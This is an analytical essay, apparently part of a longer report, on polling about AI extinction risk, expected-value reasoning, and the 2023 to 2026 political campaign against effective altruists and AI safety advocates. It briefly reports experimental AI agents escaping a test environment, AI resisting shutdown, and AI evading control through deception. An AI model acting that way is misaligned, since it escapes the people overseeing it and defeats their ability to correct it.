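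Responses also vary with who is asked. In the July 2023 poll, 70% of voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

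### Do people multiply likelihood by severity?

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) separated two meanings of concern by asking 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 possible harms, first for likelihood and then for impact. The harms ranged from biased software and economic instability to terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation. The Transformative Futures Institute, a non-profit where several of the researchers work, paid for the survey.

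Voters and experts both thought existential harms were much less likely than other harms (β = −1.49, where β is the statistical model's estimate of the difference in ratings) but more damaging (β = 0.96). Voters rated the 18 harms as more likely (β = 0.31) and more damaging (β = 0.65) than experts did, and they also thought existential harms were more likely than experts did (β = 0.66). Voters were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons.

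The experts had published at leading machine learning conferences, but only 120 of the 8,000 people the researchers emailed agreed to take part, so they may not represent the field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say which group is right. Experts may play down risks they are helping to create, and voters may overestimate risks that frighten them.

The voters' answers contain the two ingredients of an expected-value calculation, and ordinary people evidently don't need a philosopher to tell them that an unlikely event can be very bad. But nobody asked the voters to combine the ratings, and a rating scale is a poor guide to what they would have found. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 50% chance of an AI-assisted terrorist attack that kills 10,000 people, and a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion. On a seven-point scale, she might give the attack 5 for likelihood and 5 for impact,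 and extinction 2 and 7. Multiplying the ratings puts the attack first, by 25 to 14. Multiplying the actual probabilities and deaths gives:

attack: 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 expected deaths

extinction: 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths

The scale cannot show that one outcome is 800,000 times worse than the other, and expected-value arguments about AI depend on that difference.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a study from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, collected ratings of 71 short scenarios from 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts. The scenarios included "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Participants judged how likely, how risky and how beneficial each one was, and how positive or negative it was overall. Experts gave risk less weight, relative to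 benefit, than the public did, but both groups were weighing good against bad, which is roughly what a cost-benefit analysis does.

Older research cited by Brauner and colleagues gives reason to doubt that such judgements are really calculations. Across many technologies, people who think one is useful also tend to think it is safe. An analyst would have no reason to expect this, since a drug can be both very effective and very toxic. The pattern makes more sense if people derive both ratings from a general feeling about the technology.

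Americans don't seem to treat AI as a matter of absolute principle either. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and only 35.6% agreed that the benefits make it irresponsible not to create it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on existential risk, similarly found that majorities see the benefits of very advanced AI as good reasons to build it and the risks as good reasons not to.

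### Which arguments change minds?

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes. One of his objections was that language models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. The audience then asked questions.

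Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and could match the answers of 89 people out of about 180. They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and a median can only jump from one range to the next.

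The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

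Only two self-described experts lowered their estimates, so the last row is weak evidence that expertise makes people resistant. The rise among newcomers is more convincing, but the study had no control group, and some people may have given higher figures because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. Soares also had an interest in the result. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on human extinction, and its median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023.

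Soares's case doesn't depend on future generations, so the talk didn't test longtermism, and the survey can't show which part of the hour changed people's minds. The headline experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned people to different messages, but they compared news topics rather than reasons for taking extinction seriously.

To learn whether expected-value arguments put people off, researchers would have to describe the same danger in different ways to randomly chosen groups. One group might read about future generations, another about a 5% risk to people now living, a third about a scientist's warning and a fourth about an AI system that had broken into a company's computers. The researchers would also have to ask separately whether readers believed the risk, trusted the person describing it and supported doing something about it. Readers of an argument based on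 10¹⁶ lives could easily believe the risk but not trust the person describing it.

Many people evidently distrust AI executives but accept their warnings as honest, perhaps because the warnings seem to go against the executives' commercial interests. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Landymore concludes that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying", which goes a little too far, because people can think a warning is sincere without thinking it is correct.

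News events may change general attitudes less than one would expect. In the September Quinnipiac poll, which followed warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Most people also do not seem to have learned the technical argument. The Future of Life Institute found that just under half of Americans could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer knew whether AI systems can act to prevent their own shutdown. Resistance to shutdown is central to Toby Ord's account of how humanity might lose control. People who knew more about AI were more likely to consider its risks a good reason not to build the most advanced systems.

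### What people want governments to do

Support for regulation is even broader than fear of extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% did not. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

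People can favour safety standards without expecting AI to cause human extinction. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting autonomously. The same standards could address both dangers, as well as fraud and faulty medical software.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of Americans supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023. When Politico made people choose in 2026 between pausing development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing for its benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate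 their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Campaigners for a ban or for milder rules can each cite a poll that supports them, but the results are consistent if most people want caution and have no settled view about how much.

### Worry is not priority

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. Only about 2% thought extinction was likely and named AI, so most of the voters who named AI must have been thinking mainly of something other than extinction.

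These answers are hard to reconcile with expected-value reasoning. If "likely" means more than a 50% chance, the expected number of deaths among people now living is over 4 billion, and no plausible change in grocery prices compares with that. Some respondents probably agreed with an alarming statement without thinking about what it implied.

Others may have been more consistent than they look. The poll gave no date for extinction, so a voter who expects it in 300 years and cares mainly about people alive today can sensibly put prices first. A voter who thinks neither party would do anything about AI can also put prices first, since her vote would hardly change the danger. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, has a simpler explanation, that the threat stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives.

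Polls before the 3 November midterm elections found the same order of priorities. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report, lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top concerns. An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In an October survey of 1,119 adults, 85% cited the economy and 84% cited living costs (EconoTimes, *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

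Polls about work show the same gap between how people see society's prospects and their own. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that in September only 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. People object more strongly to what they can see. In one poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

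### Did the argument cost public support?

Hardly anyone has heard the arguments about astronomical numbers of future lives, so they can't have turned the public against AI safety. So few Americans understand effective altruism that even if it had made every one of them stop worrying about AI, national polls would barely change. Most people who fear AI must have got the idea somewhere else, whether from films, news reports, AI executives or their own experience with chatbots.

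The style of argument may still have lost advocates some support. Those who spent the 2010s calculating the value of the far future might have built a larger following with arguments about living people, and polls can't show whether they would have. Journalists and officials, who are probably more familiar with the longtermist case than the public is, also help decide whether a vague public fear becomes a political issue. But most voters in 2026 already believed that the danger was real and wanted rules to reduce it. They considered it less urgent than the price of food, which was going to decide their votes.

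## How did "effective altruist" become a political label?

Most Americans who fear AI couldn't say what effective altruism is, but in September 2026 the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, as though its followers would recognise effective altruism as an enemy. Over the previous three years, journalists, investors and officials had turned the name of a philosophical movement into a way of dismissing people who wanted to regulate AI. Critics complained in 2023 that effective altruists were helping AI companies avoid regulation, but by 2026 the complaint was that they were using it to hobble those companies.

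### Advisers in Washington and London

In the autumn of 2023 Politico investigated effective altruists' influence on AI policy in the United States and Britain. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the American findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three colleagues Senate leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation, each had one of these fellows working with him. Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had unveiled a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. This was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government.

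Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic added a possible motive to the argument that long-term risks were a distraction. Politico showed that the fellows had access, but influence is harder to document. It is also not clear that they were helping the industry. Licensing would have been one of the heaviest burdens proposed for AI companies, although licences can also protect established firms from newcomers.

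A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several organisations that had appeared in the capital within a few months. Most had links to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Some connections were hard for outsiders to see. The press often quoted polls on extinction from the AI Policy Institute, which had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. The institute's founder, Daniel Colson, had once helped run a project to start effective altruist groups at every college, but was trying to distance himself from effective altruism after the FTX scandal. Matsakis thought lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside this circle.

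In Britain, commentators with very different politics from the movement's left-wing critics soon made the same complaint. After the government held its AI Safety Summit that November, Spiked (2023), an online magazine that often mocks progressive causes, announced that "the weirdos have captured Westminster." It identified the weirdos by the term TESCREAL and argued that their subcultures would have stayed obscure without money from Sam Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who largely funds Open Philanthropy. Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru had developed the term to criticise the people building AI, but Spiked used it against politicians who were worried about AI.

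### A manifesto and a boardroom

In October 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that called impeding AI "a form of murder", 404 Media reported. He argued that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented.

Andreessen was counting lives too, so he needed to weigh the deaths a delay would cause against those it might prevent. If AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. If that year also lowered the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9%, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. The delay is worthwhile at those numbers, and would remain so if it lowered the risk by anything more than about 0.0125 percentage points. Andreessen's case therefore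 depends on the risk being negligible, or on delay doing little to reduce it.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) observed that Andreessen would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped at the lives AI could save. He went on to list the names under which, he said, a "mass demoralization campaign" had attacked technology for six decades, starting with "existential risk", followed by "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and others. The passage doesn't mention effective altruism, but it puts Gebru's field, AI ethics, on the same side as the longtermists she accuses of distracting people from it. Andreessen had added AI risk to a list of things that many conservatives and investors already disliked, but the list did not yet have a label for the people he blamed.

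On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. Two of the four directors who had voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2017, as Scribner notes, Open Philanthropy had reportedly given OpenAI $30 million. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of that arrangement.

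Many journalists and investors blamed effective altruism for the crisis at OpenAI. A Wall Street Journal headline attributed the crisis to a "fervent belief" that had split Silicon Valley. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI for the whole world.

Later evidence gives this explanation little support. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the directors, who had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that trust had broken down between Altman and the board, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. But the explanation had already spread, and it gave technology investors a reason to fear effective altruists. Most of these investors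 had never needed an opinion about 10¹⁶ future lives, but they now believed that people who cared about such things had nearly destroyed the most valuable AI start-up in a weekend.

### From "woke AI" to "effective altruism"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, made the charge from inside government as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In November 2025 he wrote on X that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had paid to frighten them. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the claim to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt found that a few donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, had given them more than $1 billion. She concluded that the network was "top down" rather than grassroots.

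Sacks cited a poll as proof that the donors' money had worked. In China, 83% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy, and Gallup has since found similar fear in other wealthy countries. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that people worry mainly about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors pay researchers to study. That is a good objection to the claim that donors created public distrust of AI in general. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that they made people worry about extinction, which polls suggest many people do.

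A few months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the movement's name in a dispute that had little to do with extinction. Anthropic supplied AI to the military but would not let it use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted no such limits, and at first he used an older insult, saying in January 2026 that "Department of War AI will not be woke" (the administration's name for the Defense Department). *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) reported on 25 February that the company had until Friday to give way or lose $200 million.

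That Friday Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic had "cloaked" itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and tried to "strong-arm the United States military into submission". He also accused the company of putting "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives" and referred to its "defective altruism", a pun the left-wing magazine Current Affairs had used as a headline in 2022. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War* reprints his statement.

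Neither of Anthropic's conditions relies on expected-value reasoning. A civil libertarian can oppose mass surveillance without estimating a probability, and a general can doubt that a weapon is reliable enough to choose its own targets. Anthropic replied by restating its position on surveillance and weapons and said it would fight the government's sanctions in court. Hegseth still objected to limits on military AI, but since January he had switched his label from "woke" to "effective altruism". The new label probably suited him better, because "woke" suggests disputes about race and gender, while "effective altruism" suggested rich Californians, secret motives and fraud, at least to people who remembered FTX.

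Not everyone on the right approved of the insults. That August, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in one of the resulting cases. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, an article for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) then criticised officials for making flimsy claims about national security and for berating a company on social media.

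### The campaign of September 2026

The administration turned against the whole movement after a summer of alarming news. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and reached real computer systems. A week later, about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the government to slow the automated development of advanced AI.

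In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw his posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and added that the company had no plan yet. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were all calling for a slower pace.

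The administration began responding on Monday 14 September, when Trump told Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, "The robots will not be taking over." He called the whole thing a hoax, and on social media he compared it with the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. The Defense Department posted its slogan about Americanism. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, blamed the calls for AI safety on an entrenched ideology that he found "pretty dystopian", in a Fox News interview that Scribner quotes. Sacks, who was no longer AI czar but still advised Trump, repeated his charge about the Doomer Industrial Complex. By Thursday, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

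Trump said that there was no danger, which would fully answer Coxon if true, but he gave no evidence for it. Michael objected instead to the source of the warnings. Someone could accept his objection and still think that AI might escape human control, since people with a dystopian ideology can be right about the risk.

Officials also had a more substantial argument, that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. Assessing it properly means comparing the harm from losing the race, multiplied by the chance that a pause would cause that loss, with the harm a pause might prevent. Attacks on effective altruism made that comparison less likely. Forlini suggests that this was intentional, and that the administration wanted to discredit public anxiety before Congress could turn it into law. She also mentions officials' fear that slower development would bring down a stock market that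 AI companies had lifted. The timing fits her explanation but doesn't prove what officials intended.

### Shrimp, foreigners and future people

A memo that circulated inside the White House the following week shows most clearly how the label worked. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. It is often called a White House memo, which is slightly wrong, because its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. Curi and Caputo say that the adviser drafted it with Trump in mind and wanted to portray its subjects as a fringe, cultish group out of touch with ordinary Americans.

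According to the adviser, effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and now "possible machine minds over Americans". The table groups the memo's main points by target.

| Line or theme | Target |
|---|---|
| "Future hypothetical people over the living" | A conclusion of expected-value reasoning |
| "Shrimp over families" | A conclusion of expected-value reasoning, presented as disloyalty |
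| "Possible machine minds over Americans" | A conclusion of expected-value reasoning, with nationality added |
| "Foreigners over citizens" | Comparing charities by lives saved per dollar, with nationality added |
| "Built the AI-doom pipeline", "The Anthropic knot" | Money and personal connections |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | A notorious supporter |
| Veganism and abortion | Lifestyle and party |

The line about future people is the fairest. Strong longtermists do believe that effects on the far future matter more than effects on people alive today, and Torres made the same objection in 2021 with an example about leaving a billion people in poverty. But the objection is a poor reply to the warnings that prompted the memo, because Coxon had accused AI companies of gambling with *our* lives. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion living people is alarming however little someone cares about future generations.

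The shrimp come from real calculations about animal welfare. Suppose a charity could spare a million shrimp a painful death for $1,000. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that shrimp feel pain and that, if they do, each one's pain matters a thousandth as much as a person's. The expected benefit is then:

1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 100

On these invented figures, the donation does as much good as sparing 100 people the same pain. Many readers will suspect a mistake, and the figure of a thousandth is an obvious candidate because nobody knows how to measure it. As in the arguments from astronomical stakes, a very large number of beneficiaries makes up for a small and uncertain weight.

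However, donors who make this calculation are usually choosing between charities, not taking food from their children. By adding "over families", the adviser made an unusual view about shrimp sound like a betrayal of relatives. The experiment with the grandmother and the malaria charity found that people judge such betrayals harshly.

The line about foreigners may be a less effective attack than the adviser supposed. In the pandemic experiment by Everett and colleagues, leaders who put need before nationality gained trust. American voters might feel differently about aid in an election year, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that impartiality is always unpopular.

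Accusing people who fear AI of preferring machines to Americans is stranger, because AI safety research usually aims to keep machines under human control. Some longtermists do count digital minds among the future beings whose lives could be valuable, and some effective altruists study whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Abortion is also an odd item on the list, because a philosopher who gives weight to people who don't exist yet has, if anything, more reason than most to hesitate about it.

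The rest of the memo is about people. The adviser named Amodei among those who built the effective altruist network, along with his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and her husband, Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy. The memo is right about the marriage and the jobs, but the movement began with philosophers in Oxford, so the memo overstates Amodei's part in founding it. Both Amodeis also say they don't belong to the movement. The memo doesn't directly connect him with veganism, abortion or rights for digital minds, but the label "effective altruist" makes it easy for readers to make that connection themselves.

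Officials' other remarks to Curi and Caputo were about party and background. The officials thought Anthropic had too many Biden-era liberals and strange Californians. One senior official recalled advising against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird". None of the remarks Curi and Caputo quote gives a reason to think advanced AI is safe.

### The critics' best case

The movement's critics have a much stronger argument than the one in the memo. Much of the money for research and advocacy on extreme AI risk comes from very few people. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest source. A foundation that funds researchers, think tanks, journalists' sources and congressional staff can make one opinion look like many independent ones. A senator who hears the same warning from a fellow in her office, a think tank and a pollster should know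 if the same donor pays all three.

Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, tried to document such a network for the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. His colleague Steven Adler donated to a political action committee that gets most of its money from Anthropic through another group. Two congressmen, one from each party, introduced AI safety bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Wang adds that Anthropic is one of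 the two largest sources of campaign contributions for each of them.

Readers of the letter would have benefited from knowing about some of these connections. But Wang claims to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort", and the connections don't establish that. Activists who have prepared for years will respond quickly when something happens, whether or not they planned to exploit it, and OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in themselves. Some of the links are also weak. Wang treats an account on the Effective Altruism Forum as a sign of affiliation, and describes Jason Crawford, who is best known for promoting technological progress, as an effective altruist. The Forecasting Research Institute is an especially weak example for the critics, since its superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38%, which doesn't suggest that its funders were buying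 alarming numbers.

Effective altruists' spending also needs to be compared with the technology industry's. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 alone. Open Philanthropy's $330 million covered several years and paid for a lot of technical research as well as policy work, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they make it hard to argue that the industry was helpless against a well-funded movement.

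The critics' point about democracy holds even if nothing is secret, because effective altruists are unlike most of the people whose laws they want to influence. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left, about 69% were male and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. Many also give strangers, animals or future generations a weight that few voters would give them. A citizen who rejects those values may reasonably ask whether the person drafting a senator's AI bill accepts them, because the answer could affect which dangers the bill covers and how much people would have to sacrifice to prevent them. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised a similar concern from within the field in 2021, and neither wanted people to stop worrying about existential risk.

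### Who is giving the warnings?

Disclosure would address some of these complaints, but it would not settle whether the risk is real. Adelstein told Roytburg that wealthy people's belief in a danger is no argument against its being real. A funder's influence is a good reason to discount a probability that rests on somebody's judgement, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to discount a break-in that the companies involved have confirmed.

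The label also fits fewer and fewer of the people who warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became famous for building neural networks. Altman, whom effective altruists supposedly tried to oust in 2023, joined the calls for a slowdown in 2026. Musk once described William MacAskill's philosophy as close to his own, but he is building AI as fast as he can, and few people would call him a liberal who hates the Pentagon.

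Trump's own supporters are the hardest people to fit under the label. More than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Humans First, which organised the letter, had effective altruists among its founders. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some of Trump's allies suspected an "astroturf" campaign, in which rich donors hide behind apparently ordinary citizens. Sacks promoted the same accusation. It is fair to ask who founded and funds Humans First, and the group's conservative members might want to know too. But Bannon is not known for sharing effective altruists' concern for foreigners and animals. If critics count his signature as effective altruism, the term no longer refers to a set of beliefs and means little more than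 wanting the government to check AI models.

The administration's opponents did not defend the movement either. During the same weeks, Futrelle and Gyauch-Lewis attacked it from the left for serving the Silicon Valley elite that officials accused it of sabotaging. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company, and so had money at stake, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and their claims about AI safety worthless. An accusation that appeals to both parties for opposite reasons is useful to a politician because people can accept it without agreeing on what the movement has done wrong.

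Effective altruists have tried to answer criticism by explaining themselves. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, quotes Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, as saying that some of the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith. He denied that effective altruism and AI safety are the same thing, and said that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. That may be true of the whole movement, which includes many small donors to health charities, but in 2025 Coefficient Giving spent more than three times as much on long-term and existential risks as on global health and development.

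Nadav Brandes, a geneticist whom AFP met at an effective altruism conference in New York, was sceptical when the movement took up AI and now thinks he was wrong. He said nobody would take the issue very seriously today without the movement's pioneers. Sacks could quote that remark to support his own account, but both men probably exaggerate the movement's influence, since many scientists came to the same worry in other ways. Robinson was pleased with the turnout at the conference and said people had become curious about effective altruism since the attacks began. This is plausible, because the president's allies had been publicly criticising the movement for two months.

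## Did suspicion of the argument change what governments did?

In September 2026 the Trump administration spent two weeks ridiculing people who warned about AI, then got the leading AI companies to promise outside safety audits. Officials' remarks about effective altruists are therefore a poor guide to what governments do, and insults alone can't show that suspicion of AI risk arguments changed a policy.

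Better evidence would be a document from the time in which an official rejects a measure because the danger is speculative or because effective altruists are behind it, especially if the proposal then changed in the way the objector wanted. The ideal test would put the same bill to the same government twice, once with an argument about 10¹⁶ future lives and once with an argument about ordinary public safety. Nobody has done that, although California came fairly close with two bills a year apart. Officials' stated reasons may also not be their real ones, because AI companies opposed many of these measures over their cost, and politicians who give way to an industry rarely say so.

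### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A few days earlier, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. He was appealing to a small chance of an enormous loss, although he gave no numbers.

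Critics replied that existential risk was a distraction from present harms. In an open letter, more than 100 trade unions, charities and campaign groups called the summit a missed opportunity, too concerned with remote existential risks and too close to the companies that talked about them. In a speech in London that week, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him.

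These objections had little visible effect. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also covered bias and privacy, possibly as a concession to the critics. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and the United States announced one of its own.

The French organisers of the February 2025 summit in Paris took "safety" out of the title and gave much of the programme to jobs, investment and public services. That was roughly what the letter-writers of 2023 had wanted, but France had its own reasons. President Macron used the event to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, and France had a young AI company, Mistral, to promote.

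J. D. Vance, the new US vice-president, told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that "hand-wringing" about it would not win the future. He also showed some distrust of the people giving warnings, saying that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. But most of his speech was about censorship, jobs and European regulation of American firms.

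The United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement. The British government said it lacked practical detail and did not adequately address national security, so Britain is unlikely to have found it too alarmist. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity because it had said too little about the dangers. A year later, at the next summit, in India, the American delegation took the same position as Vance. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "the rejection of global governance" as a way for countries to keep control of their own AI.

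### A new name in London

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. If talk of speculative catastrophe had embarrassed ministers, they could have used the change to drop the subject. Instead, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

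Kyle (2025) gave the same explanation to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department. He still worried about the future. When he announced the change, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he spoke of AI agents that can act on their own and cited an international safety report led by Yoshua Bengio. That summer the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

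Critics of the Bletchley summit were no happier with the change. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), from a group that studies the power of technology companies, criticised the institute's new partnership with military scientists. Suspicion of AI risk arguments may have influenced the choice of "security" over "safety", since it sounds less like science fiction. But no minister gave that as a reason, and the work the institute moved away from was on present harms.

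### Biden's order and the RAND Corporation

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report the results of their safety tests to the government. The order's examples of dangerous abilities included evading human control through deception, which is close to what Toby Ord had described three years earlier.

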